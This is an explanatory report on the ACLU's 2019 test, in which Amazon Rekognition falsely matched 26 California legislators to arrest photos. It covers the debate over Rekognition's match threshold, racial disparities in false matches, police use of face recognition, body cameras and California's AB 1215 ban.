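# Amazon Rekognition's false matches of 26 California legislators to arrest photos, August 2019

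## What the ACLU tested and what it found

On 13 August 2019, the Northern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) announced that Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, had falsely matched 26 of California's 120 state legislators (21.7%) to arrest photos of other people. Phil Ting, a Democratic Assemblymember from San Francisco, was one of the 26. Techwire reported that he had never been arrested. He wrote AB 1215, a bill to keep face recognition out of police body cameras, which the governor signed that October. Amazon replied that the ACLU had misused Rekognition by leaving it at its default setting.

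The announcement took place at a press conference at the State Capitol in Sacramento. The ACLU's notice of the event, which MediaJustice reprinted, listed four speakers: Ting, the ACLU attorney Matt Cagle, Oussama Mokeddem of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and Steven Renderos of MediaJustice, a national advocacy group based in Oakland. Reggie Jones-Sawyer, an Assemblymember from Los Angeles, also spoke, and he too was one of the 26, according to Courthouse News' *Facial Recognition Fail Spurs Bid to Ban It From Police Cameras*. Ting said the test demonstrated that the software was "absolutely not ready for prime time", according to Route Fifty's *Facial Recognition Software Incorrectly Flags 26 State Lawmakers as Criminals, ACLU Says* (2019). Renderos said legislators made good subjects because if the software could misidentify elected officials, it could misidentify anyone.

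### How a face search works

Rekognition is an Amazon cloud service that analyzes images customers upload and returns data about what they contain. Amazon launched it in 2016 and marketed it as a general image-analysis tool. By July 2019, its features included reading text in pictures and recognizing celebrities. The ACLU used its face search, which compares one photo (the probe photo) with every face in a database and returns the most similar ones. Customers have to build the database themselves, as the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had already done with its own booking photos.

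Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that runs Rekognition, describes the process in a service card, a public document on the product's uses and limits. The software finds the face in an image, crops it, turns it upright and converts it into a "face vector", a set of numbers that represents the face. The database stores these vectors, not the pictures. In a search, the software compares the probe photo's vector with each stored vector and gives every pair a similarity score from 0 to 100. It reports as matches only the faces that score at or above a threshold the customer sets, with the highest first. AWS wrote the card for the October 2024 release, five years after the test, but the outline fits the ACLU's description of its procedure.

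Lighting, head angle, expression and image quality all affect a similarity score, so two photos of the same person can score low and photos of two strangers can score high. This can lead to a false match, where the software reports a match between photos of two different people, or a missed match, where it fails to match two photos of the same person.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Patrick Grother, who runs the face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explained the trade-off in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). His example was the shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, where officials searched the state's face database to identify a suspect who would not give a name. Grother said the threshold can be practically zero when there is a single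 search and investigators are free to go through the list of candidates themselves. A high threshold suits an agency that runs an enormous number of searches or has few staff to check the results.

Setting a threshold is optional in Rekognition, and the default is 80, according to *SearchFacesByImage*, AWS's developer reference page for face search. The default was the same when the ACLU ran its tests. Amazon gave the figure in a July 2018 blog post, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, and Cagle repeated it at the 2019 press conference.

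News reports usually called this setting "80 percent confidence", confusing confidence with similarity. In AWS's *Comparing faces in images*, similarity measures how alike two faces are. Confidence measures how likely a box drawn on an image is to contain a face. A sharp portrait can therefore have a confidence of nearly 100 and a low similarity to every face in the database. AWS has also mixed up the two terms. Its reference page describes the threshold as a minimum "confidence" in the match, several of its code samples print "% confidence" after the similarity score, and one Java sample prints the face-detection confidence where the similarity score belongs.

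A similarity score of 80 does not mean that four in five matches are right, though the phrase "80 percent confidence" suggests it. The share of matches that are right also depends on whether the person in the probe photo is in the database. All 26 legislators had a match that scored 80 or more, and all 26 matches were wrong. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes the score as a measure of how likely two faces are to belong to the same person, but adds that even 99% does not guarantee that they do.

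### The design of the test

*Facial Recognition Technology Falsely Identifies 26 California Legislators with Mugshots*, a press release from the ACLU of Northern California, describes the method in a few sentences. The ACLU compared every state legislator with 25,000 public arrest photos and said it modeled the test on known police uses of the technology. Vice reported that Cagle gave more detail at the press conference, saying the ACLU ran 120 photos, one per legislator, at the default threshold of 80.

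The ACLU searched for 120 legislators in a database of 25,000 arrest photos, which amounts to three million comparisons. Twenty-six legislators were falsely matched, so there were at least 26 false matches, or about nine per million comparisons. The true figure may be higher, since the ACLU counted legislators and one legislator can match several arrest photos. False matches were very rare in any single comparison, but each search made 25,000 comparisons, so about one legislator in five was falsely matched. For the same reason, the AWS service card warns that databases with more people carry a greater risk of lookalikes.

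The test measured Rekognition's false match rate for these photos at this threshold, but not how often it would have found a person who was in the database. Nothing in the ACLU's account suggests that any legislator's own arrest photo was among the 25,000. If none was, the correct result for all 120 searches was no match, so a program that never reported a match would have scored perfectly.

An outside expert, whom the ACLU did not name, checked the results. The ACLU's release called the person "an independent expert from UC Berkeley", while Gizmodo reported that Cagle, at the press conference, described a computer scientist who had most recently worked at Berkeley. Neither account describes the check, so the expert may have rerun the searches or only looked through the pairs to confirm that they showed different people.

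The ACLU published the legislators' names with its release, but not the portraits, the arrest photos, the similarity scores or a note on methods. The lack of scores is the most serious gap because it bears directly on Amazon's complaint about the threshold. Every false match scored between 80 and 100, but a reader cannot tell whether a given legislator's match scored 81 or 99. Anyone with an Amazon account could run a similar test for a few dollars, but repeating this one would require the same portraits, the same arrest photos and the version of the software that Amazon was running in the summer of 2019.

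### The legislators

The ACLU of Northern California also used the result in a campaign sheet for AB 1215, *One false match is one too many*, which lists matched legislators by surname and chamber. The 11 senators are Archuleta, Beall, Bradford, Dahle, Galgiani, Glazer, Hill, Hueso, Jones, Morrell and Wiener. The 14 Assembly members are Bigelow, Chau, Chiu, Cooper, Diep, Garcia, Gray, Jones-Sawyer, Kamlager-Dove, Ramos, Rodriguez, Santiago, Stone and Ting. By the ACLU's count, more than half of the 26 matched legislators were people of color.

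The sheet does not list party affiliations. Ting and Jones-Sawyer were Democrats, and KTVU's *Facial recognition software erroneously matched 1 in 5 California lawmakers for criminals* identifies David Chiu and Scott Wiener as Democrats.

Those two lists contain 25 names, but the sheet gives the total as 26. *Facial-recognition technology flagged 26 California lawmakers as criminals* (2019), a news story from the day of the announcement, reports that one of the legislators declined to have their photo released, which probably explains the difference. That legislator remains unidentified, as does "Garcia", whom the sheet lists without a first name.

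### The test on Congress a year earlier

The California test repeated, on a smaller legislature, one that the same ACLU branch had published in July 2018. Snow (2018), an attorney at the branch, described the method in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU built a searchable database from 25,000 publicly available arrest photos, then searched it with public photos of every sitting member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default match settings. The test cost $12.33. The ACLU of Northern California said that an independent expert had verified those results too, and it compared the procedure to the way the Oregon sheriff's office was using Rekognition.

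The software falsely matched 28 members of Congress, three senators and 25 representatives. The ACLU published all 28 names and their parties. Fifteen were Democrats and 13 were Republicans, from states across the country. Amazon said in a blog post replying to the test that 535 members were searched, which gives a false match rate of 5.2%.

California's rate was about four times as high as the rate in the ACLU's 2018 test. At the 2018 rate, the ACLU would have found about six false matches among the 120 legislators instead of 26, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The database was no larger in 2019, so its size cannot explain the increase, and the ACLU reported using the default threshold both times. The cause is otherwise unknown because the data are unpublished. At the press conference, Cagle cautioned against equating the two tests because they used different images and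 potentially different algorithms.

Amazon updated Rekognition's face matching in November 2018, between the two tests. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018), the update gave 30% more correct "best" matches in searches of large collections, and more consistent similarity scores when lighting, pose or appearance varied. Amazon said customers could therefore raise their thresholds to avoid false matches. But changing how scores are calculated can also move the score for two different people from just below 80 to just above it, or the reverse, even while it improves the ranking of true matches. Scores of 80 from July 2018 and August 2019 may therefore not be comparable.

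Differences in the photos could also explain the result. If California's official portraits resembled booking photos more closely than the congressional ones did, in lighting, pose or image quality, more of them could have crossed the threshold. The ACLU may also have used a different set of 25,000 arrest photos in 2019, since its release does not specify where they came from. Differences between the two groups of legislators could matter too, because legislators who look more like the people in the arrest photos, in age, sex or ethnicity, would draw more false matches from the same software at the same setting. A researcher could separate these explanations only by running both sets of portraits through one version of Rekognition against one set of arrest photos.

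## Whether the 80% threshold made the test unfair

Amazon blamed the 26 false matches on the ACLU's settings. A company spokeswoman told Route Fifty that the ACLU was "once again knowingly misusing and misrepresenting Amazon Rekognition to make headlines". Amazon advised police to use a threshold of 99%, not the default of 80%, and to treat a match as only one factor in a human decision.

### Amazon's case

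Amazon argued that the right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. After the 2018 test on Congress, the company said 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals but not for identifying people, according to Gizmodo. Matt Wood, a general manager at AWS, wrote in a blog post on 27 July 2018 that police should use a threshold of at least 99%. In the extracts on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, he added that police used Rekognition almost exclusively to narrow down possible matches, which people then reviewed. If so, the ACLU had tested only the first of two steps, at a threshold Amazon did not recommend for police.

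Wood also reported that Amazon had rerun the test with the threshold at 99%, searching for all 535 members of Congress in a collection of 850,000 faces, 34 times as many as the ACLU had used. The misidentification rate "dropped to zero", he wrote in a passage that the CCTV User Group quoted. The larger collection strengthens the result because it made false matches more likely. In January 2019, Wood described a second test in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, AWS's response to a different study of Rekognition. Amazon compared photos from parliamentary websites with Megaface, a research dataset of one million images, and again found no false matches at 99%.

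Amazon also complained in early 2019 that the ACLU and researchers at MIT had refused to publish their data and test settings, according to *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO called this false because MIT's method had been public for about a year. That rebuts the complaint about MIT but not about the ACLU, which disclosed its threshold but never published its arrest photos. AWS's service terms, as updated in May 2026, require anyone who publishes a benchmark to include all the information needed to replicate it (AWS, 2026), a standard neither ACLU test would meet.

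### The ACLU's case

The ACLU replied that it had used the product as Amazon supplied it, with one default threshold for every purpose. In 2018 the ACLU had also pointed out that Amazon's website showed an 80% threshold under "Face-Based User Verification". Verifying a user means identifying a person, a task for which Amazon had just called 80% inappropriate. The ACLU concluded that the product was "dangerous out of the box".

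Amazon also changed its advice, recommending a threshold of 95% on 26 July 2018 and 99% the next day, as the ACLU (2018) noted in a press statement. The first recommendation was for "at least 95%", so the two do not strictly conflict. But Wood presented 99% as advice already in Amazon's documentation, which makes the previous day's lower figure hard to explain.

In June 2017, Amazon published a blog post with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, on how to find people in arrest photos. The example in the post used a threshold of 85%. Chris Adzima, an analyst at the sheriff's office, wrote the post, according to Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff's Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*.

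### How police used the software

Rekognition did not enforce a 99% threshold. In August 2019, Cagle told Vice by email that the figure did not reflect how people used the product in practice, and he cited a Gizmodo story from earlier that year. For that story, *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined*, Menegus had asked the Washington County Sheriff's Office, the only police customer Amazon acknowledged, whether it followed Amazon's advice. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," its spokesperson replied. Amazon told Gizmodo that police who did not use a 99% threshold were not using Rekognition irresponsibly. It declined to say whether it tracked its customers' thresholds.

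The Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police* gives a fuller account by Washington Post journalists who spent two days with the deputies in March 2019. Deputies in their patrol cars could search more than 300,000 jail photos. They could also search with artists' sketches. Adzima had removed the similarity scores from the display and made every search return five faces, however low they scored, because deputies who got no results wondered whether they had made a mistake. Deputies were trained with a copy of the office's policy and a short slide presentation, which included a search for O.J. Simpson that had returned a white man with a beard.

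A search for each of the 120 California legislators in that system would have returned 600 faces, all of them wrong if the jail had never booked any of the legislators. The ACLU's 80% threshold was therefore stricter than the practice of Amazon's best-known police customer. But the two are not quite comparable, because the sheriff's office said it had only ever viewed the results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. Its system also ranked the faces without showing scores, so neither an 80% nor a 99% threshold describes how it worked. One county is also weak evidence about police in general, though Amazon refused to say whether it had other police customers.

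Using no threshold had an advantage for the sheriff's office. One of its slides showed a correct match that scored 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have discarded. When Gizmodo's story appeared, Wood defended the office on Twitter, saying that people reviewed every lead, and an AWS spokesman said the police were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads", POGO reported. Amazon then published guidelines in which it again told police to use 99 when identifying people. If a sheriff's office could acceptably use no threshold, it is hard to see why using 80 was misuse by the ACLU, unless the difference was the human review.

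### What the searches at 99 show

Amazon's reruns are good evidence that a high threshold removes most false matches, but weaker evidence that it removes all of them. Finding none in 535 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/535, or 0.6%. At that rate, about one in twenty runs of 535 searches would still produce no false matches. That rate is still far below the 21.7% found in the California test.

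Amazon's test also used different photos. Its 850,000 faces came from a dataset that academic researchers commonly use, not from arrest records. Booking photos and official portraits are both usually front-facing pictures of adults, so photos of two strangers may get higher similarity scores there than in a more varied research dataset. Amazon also reported only false matches, which means little without the rate of missed matches at a threshold of 99. The sheriff's slide shows that a threshold of 99 can miss a correct match, but not how often.

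An independent test in 2020 helps to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the photos. For *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians*, the technology website Comparitech searched four random sets of 25,000 arrest photos for 530 members of Congress and 1,429 British parliamentarians, then averaged the results. At a threshold of 80, Rekognition falsely matched 32 members of Congress (6.0%) and 73 British politicians (5.1%). Comparitech gives the American rate as 13%, which does not fit its counts. Only 12 politicians had a false match at 90 or above, and none had one at 95 or above. Comparitech released the photos and scores of every politician who matched at 70 or more. The test could not measure missed matches because the database contained no photos of the politicians.

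Amazon was therefore right about the effect of the threshold. With arrest photos like the ACLU's, the false matches disappeared even below the threshold Amazon recommended. If the California scores followed the same pattern, about three of the 26 legislators would have matched at 90% and none at 99%. The ACLU could settle this by publishing the scores. But Comparitech also confirmed that the default threshold produces false matches, at about the rate the ACLU had found for Congress.

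### How database size changes the result

A short calculation gives an idea of how much the size of the database matters. Suppose that every comparison between two different people has the same chance, *f*, of producing a false match, and that the comparisons are independent. A search of *N* photos then produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

In California, *N* was 25,000 and the rate was 21.7%, so *f* was about 9.8 in a million. Washington County's database had 300,000 photos, 12 times as many as the ACLU's. A search of the ACLU's database had a 78.3% chance of producing no false match. At the same setting, the chance for the county's database would have been 0.783^12, or about 5%, so about 95% of searches would have produced at least one false match.

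The table repeats the calculation for three other results. The last comes from iBeta, a testing laboratory that ran Rekognition at a threshold of 95 on high-quality identity photos. In its service card, AWS reports that the software rejected 99.99988% of non-matching pairs in the worst-performing of six demographic groups, a rate of about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons.

| Test | Threshold | False matches per million comparisons | Searches with a false match, 25,000 photos | Searches with a false match, 300,000 photos |
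|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU, California, 2019 | 80 | 9.8 | 21.7% | 95% |
| ACLU, Congress, 2018 | 80 | 2.2 | 5.2% | 48% |
| Comparitech, Congress, 2020 | 80 | 2.5 | 6.0% | 53% |
| iBeta, worst-performing group | 95 | 1.2 | 3.0% | 30% |

The figures for 300,000 photos are probably too high, because the assumptions behind them are not quite true. Some people have more lookalikes than others. If the same people account for most of the false matches, the share of searches that return a false match grows more slowly as the database expands. In the extreme case, where 21.7% of people falsely match someone in every database and the rest never do, that share would stay at 21.7%. A jail's database also holds several photos of anyone booked more than once, so it contains fewer people than photos.

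At iBeta's rate of 1.2 false matches per million comparisons, Comparitech should have found about 59 in each run of 49 million comparisons at a threshold of 95, but it found none. This may be partly because iBeta's figure describes only the worst-performing group. Amazon's rerun at 99 also suggests a much lower rate. Its upper limit of 0.6% for 850,000 faces would be about 0.2% for 300,000, provided arrest photos produced false matches at the same rate as the academic ones.

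### Whether human review catches false matches

Amazon's defense of Washington County depended on the people who checked the results. Their task is difficult because a face search selects the faces that look most like the suspect, so even the wrong candidates tend to be lookalikes. AWS's public guide to facial recognition cites a NIST study as evidence that even older software can outperform people at recognizing faces. If so, a second look at the photos is a weak safeguard, and investigators need other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time. Marc Brown, an Oregon public defender, warned in the Daily Herald report that the face search could bias that work too, because investigators would look for evidence to support the computer's match.

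Wrongful arrests show that review can fail. By June 2026, more than a dozen in the United States had been linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). That month, ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reported that Robert Dillon, of Florida, was suing several agencies over an arrest he blamed on the technology.

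Another case arose in Florence, Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, the department's own policy allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in November 2026 and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI identification.

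In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). She alleges that police treated a facial recognition match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made the same mistake with search results.

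None of these arrests has a known link to Rekognition, so they are evidence about police review rather than Amazon's software. The Kentucky case is the most relevant because, according to Osorio, the department had the safeguard Amazon recommends and a detective ignored it. But the arrests do not show how often review fails, because nobody has counted the false matches that officers correctly rejected.

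Some mistakes may also go unnoticed. In Washington County, deputies did not have to mention face searches in their arrest reports. Sheriff's officials credited the software with dozens of arrests, but the Post's records request produced only nine case reports that mentioned it. Deputies and public defenders there said in 2019 that nobody had yet challenged an arrest by claiming the match was mistaken.

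### Amazon's pause on police use

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for one year. It said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Organizations that search for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the software. In May 2021, Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021).

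Amazon's pause is narrower than its announcement suggested. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's terms for *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* and found that a limit to "criminal investigations" first appeared on 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement. The magazine was following up a January 2024 report that the FBI was using Rekognition. The Justice Department had described a project to find items such as weapons and nudity in images, without mentioning faces, and the FBI would not say whether it could use the face features. Amazon said that nothing in the description showed a violation.

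Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, has alleged in a British lawsuit that the company broke its pause on police use of Rekognition by selling its biometric services to UK law enforcement. Amazon says it has kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

The pause was still in force under the terms AWS updated in May 2026, which bar "police departments" from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to identify or locate missing persons. Separate rules cover "law enforcement agencies", which the terms define broadly enough to include federal investigators. If such an agency uses face comparison in a criminal investigation, a trained person must examine the evidence independently before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must also tell the public how it uses face recognition.

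These rules set no minimum threshold. Amazon still publicly recommends a 99% threshold for police, and its terms require customers to follow its technical documentation, but a customer could reasonably read a recommendation as optional. Wood wrote in 2018 that the government could reasonably specify the threshold police must use.

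## What the result shows about race and about body cameras

The ACLU stressed that more than half of the 26 falsely matched legislators were people of color. It also argued from the result that the same kind of software would do serious harm in police body cameras.

### The racial makeup of the false matches

The ACLU of Northern California said "more than half" of the 26 falsely matched legislators were people of color, which means at least 14, but it gave no exact count and did not compare the figure with the makeup of the Legislature. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Diversity in the California Statehouse* put non-Hispanic whites at 54% of state legislators just after the November 2020 election, so about 46%, or 55 of 120, were people of color. The share may have been slightly different in August 2019. In January 2019, the news site CalMatters put Latinos at just over 20% of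 the new Legislature but gave no total for white members.

If the false matches had fallen on legislators at random, about 12 of the 26 would have been people of color. A random draw of 26 of the 120 legislators would include 14 or more people of color about 24% of the time, so chance could easily explain the gap. Even if people of color had held only 40% of the seats, a count that high would occur about 8% of the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only if the count reached 17, which the ACLU would probably have described as "about two-thirds". But 26 cases are too few to rule out a real difference.

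The 2018 test on Congress is better evidence about race. Snow reported that people of color made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. That is 11 of the 28 false matches, compared with the five or six expected if errors were equally likely for every member. The falsely matched members included six from the Congressional Black Caucus, among them the civil rights leader John Lewis.

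| Test | People of color among false matches | People of color among members | False match rate, members of color | False match rate, white members | Probability of so large a share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2018 | 39% (11 of 28) | 20% | 10% | 4% | 1.3% |
| California, 2019 | At least 54% (14 of 26) | About 46% | At least 25% | At most 18% | At most 24% |

The mix of faces in a database affects the number of false matches, so even the gap in Congress does not prove that the software was worse at telling people of color apart. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) illustrates this with an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches 10 in every million pairs of different women and 0.1 in every million pairs of different men, and it never matches a woman to a man. A search for a woman then produces 20,000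 × 10/1,000,000 = 0.2 false matches on average, and a search for a man produces 0.008. If the two rates were equal, a search for a man would produce four times as many false matches as a search for a woman, because the database holds four times as many men.

The racial makeup of the ACLU's arrest photos is unknown. If Black and Latino people were overrepresented in them, the racial gap in false matches among members of Congress could have arisen even with software that was equally accurate for everyone. Whether the gap came from the photos or the software affects whether better software would close it, but matters little to a person whom police wrongly suspect, since police search arrest photos too.

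### The study of gender errors

At the press conference, Jones-Sawyer said face recognition was particularly inaccurate for people of color and women. The best-known evidence about Rekognition came from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), published in January 2019, which tested how well services from Amazon, Microsoft and IBM guessed the gender of people in photos. According to Eticas Foundation's *Gender and racial bias across facial recognition systems*, Rekognition made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but mistook darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time.

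Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching faces. Software guesses gender by putting one face in a category, while matching compares two faces and needs no categories, so the software could be bad at guessing gender and still match faces well. Amazon was right about this, and NIST lists confusing face "analysis" with "recognition" among the common faults in coverage of the subject. The study's 31% figure is not a false match rate and can't be used to estimate one. The study was still a reason to test Rekognition's matching group by group, because NIST traces uneven false match rates partly to training photos that lack diversity, a problem that could affect both tasks.

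### False matches by group in NIST's tests

NIST published direct evidence on face matching in December 2019, four months after the California test and too late for the debate on AB 1215. The study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, Biometric Update reported. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition. NIST found higher rates of false matches for African American women in a search of 1.6 million FBI arrest photos, the part of the study most like the ACLU's test. Some algorithms did not show this pattern, and those whose results differed least between demographic groups were also among the most accurate.

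Joy Buolamwini called the NIST report a "comprehensive rebuttal" of claims that bias was not an issue. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argued that bias could not be inherent in the technology, because six suppliers' search algorithms had no detectable differences in false matches between demographic groups. The two readings are compatible, since many products had the problem and a few did not, but neither shows whether Rekognition had it.

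The differences persist in NIST's December 2025 update, for which it searched a database of about 728,000 border photos for matches to about 858,000 good, visa-style photos. In the examples NIST highlights, searches for West African women produced false matches about 19 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for East Asian women did so about 200 times as often. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The database held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains a small part of the 200-fold difference. When NIST adjusted for group size, the rate for West African women was about 60 times the rate for Eastern European women with one algorithm and about four times with another.

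Age widens the range of false match rates further. At the same threshold, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. This complicates Amazon's defense of the 99% threshold, because even a high threshold can leave a wide gap between groups. NIST therefore advises agencies to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches.

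### From portraits to body cameras

The ACLU searched with official portraits, which are usually posed and well lit, and tested no body camera footage. Ting nevertheless said the result showed that the software was not ready, "let alone for use in body cameras". The argument is that software that fails on good photos will do worse on footage from a dark street. Poorer images reliably lead to more missed matches, but only sometimes to more false ones.

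NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists several causes of missed matches, including underexposed dark skin, overexposed fair skin, and a camera that is too high or too low for the person being photographed. A camera on an officer's chest films most adults' faces from below. Motion blur and distance further reduce the detail in the image.

A bad image can also cause a false match. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) showed a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against someone else's photo. Both kinds of error also increased as the head turned away from the camera. Grother said recognition works within a "capture envelope" of acceptable conditions, such as a head turned no more than about five degrees to either side. NIST says that outside this envelope, poor quality can widen or narrow the differences in false matches between groups, depending on the algorithm.

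Face recognition software has become much better at handling video. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage of moving people. The share of people missed fell from 35% to 5% on a concourse, and from 62% to 20% in news video, where faces are often turned away. Amazon was not among the 11 developers in the 2024 round, and none of the footage in the comparison came from body cameras.

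### Scanning everyone who passes

An investigator with a suspect's photo runs one search, while a body camera that scans continuously runs one for every face it records. Few of those people are on the police list, so for almost all of them, as for the 120 legislators, the only correct result is no match.

If one officer's camera recorded 1,000 people in a shift and software compared them with a list of 7,000, it would make seven million comparisons, more than twice as many as in the California test. The software would wrongly flag about 66 people at the false match rate the ACLU found in California, or about 15 at the rate it found for Congress. Both figures assume the 80% threshold and images as good as official portraits.

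A recent police trial had a much lower rate of false matches. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months in 2026 and reported nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* report. That is about one for every 153,000 faces. Although the cameras were on or near police vehicles rather than worn by officers, they scanned people in public places.

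Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate. The police divided by the number of faces scanned, which makes almost any system look accurate when few of those people are on the list. The share of alerts that were wrong is more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust one. Police credited the alerts with 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each came from a separate alert, about 3% of alerts were wrong. The police commissioner said nobody was arrested because of a false alert, though each false alert led to an encounter with an officer. The reported figures do not show how many people on the list the cameras missed.

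### Axon's decision and its return to the idea

Two months before the California test, the body camera maker Axon announced that it would not add face recognition to its cameras. Its ethics board had concluded that it could not "ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras", as quoted in the ACLU's release. According to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, studies showing biased results by race, gender and age were among the biggest concerns that led Axon and other companies to hold back. Better software could resolve the concern about bias.

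In December 2025, Axon began a trial of body cameras with facial recognition with police in Edmonton, Canada. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, and the software looked for about 7,000 people on a watch list. It ran automatically but didn't alert officers to matches. Specialists reviewed the matches afterwards, so the trial tested the equipment but not how officers would act on a match. Barry Friedman, who had chaired Axon's ethics board and helped block the technology, objected to the trial, UNB reported.

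The Israeli company Corsight AI supplied the matching software. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, a "critical fault" stopped it from working for a week, and police asked for three more weeks. Edmonton's police do not appear to have published any accuracy results. According to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), Alberta's privacy commissioner had criticized the police for starting before the privacy assessment was complete, and was still reviewing the project in April 2026. The police commission had no objections.

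Axon has since announced a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Axon (2026) promotes it as a way for officers to capture licenses and documents and quickly get information about them.

### The case against accurate cameras

Cagle also argued that face recognition on body cameras would be a problem even if it made no errors. "It's not a problem that can be fixed by tweaking an algorithm," he told reporters, according to Courthouse News. He said body cameras were meant to make police more transparent and accountable, and that face recognition would turn them into a tool for watching the public. He argued that people should be able to attend a protest without the government recording who and where they are.

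The objection to tracking people's movements does not depend on the 26 false matches, so the test does not support it. The objection would be just as strong if Rekognition had made no mistakes, and in one respect stronger, because a more accurate system would keep a more complete record of those movements.

Events in Alberta fit Cagle's concern that the purpose of body cameras could change. The province required all its police forces to adopt the cameras in 2023 and called this a transparency measure. Less than three years later, Edmonton police were using them to search for faces. Kate Robertson of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, called the trial "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab, *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*, 2026).

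The best reply is that police can scan faces without keeping a record of everyone. Police in Western Australia said their system blurred the faces of people who were not on the list and deleted the images immediately. Under that rule, a camera at a protest would keep no record of most of the crowd. Civil Liberties Australia objects to the scan itself, which police carried out "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever". The rule also protects only people the police leave off the list, and the Australian list included people officers wanted to find for a welfare check.

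## How the test was used to pass AB 1215, and what became of the law

The ACLU announced the 26 false matches four weeks before the California Senate voted on AB 1215. The Assembly had passed the bill in May, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 8 October 2019. The law banned face recognition in police body cameras for three years, but the kind of search the ACLU had tested remained legal.

### What AB 1215 prohibited

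AB 1215 barred California police from installing, activating or using a "biometric surveillance system" with body cameras or similar devices that officers wore or carried, or with anything those devices had recorded. The final text, the California Legislature's *Law enforcement* (2019), applied the term to any software that identified people by their faces or other physical or behavioral traits, or that used such traits to judge a person's mood, state of mind or dangerousness.

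Because the ban extended to recordings, an officer could not later search arrest photos for a face from body camera footage, or ask another agency or a company to do it. The law covered local police, sheriffs, district attorneys, the highway patrol and the state Department of Justice, among others, but not federal agencies.

The law had two exceptions. Police could use software to blur people in footage before releasing it outside the agency, and they could use a mobile fingerprint scanner to identify a lawfully detained person who had no identification. Neither tool could keep any biometric data.

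Under AB 1215, anyone could ask a court to order an agency to stop violating the law, or to declare that the agency had violated it. The law did not provide for damages, but it left other legal remedies in place. It expired on 1 January 2023.

Under AB 1215, California police could still search arrest photos as the ACLU had done, as long as the photo they searched with did not come from an officer's camera. Los Angeles police had used face recognition nearly 30,000 times since 2009, including on images from surveillance cameras, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report that appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Law enforcement agencies* (2024). San Francisco and Oakland had gone further in 2019, banning their police and other city agencies from using the technology.

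### The case for and against the ban

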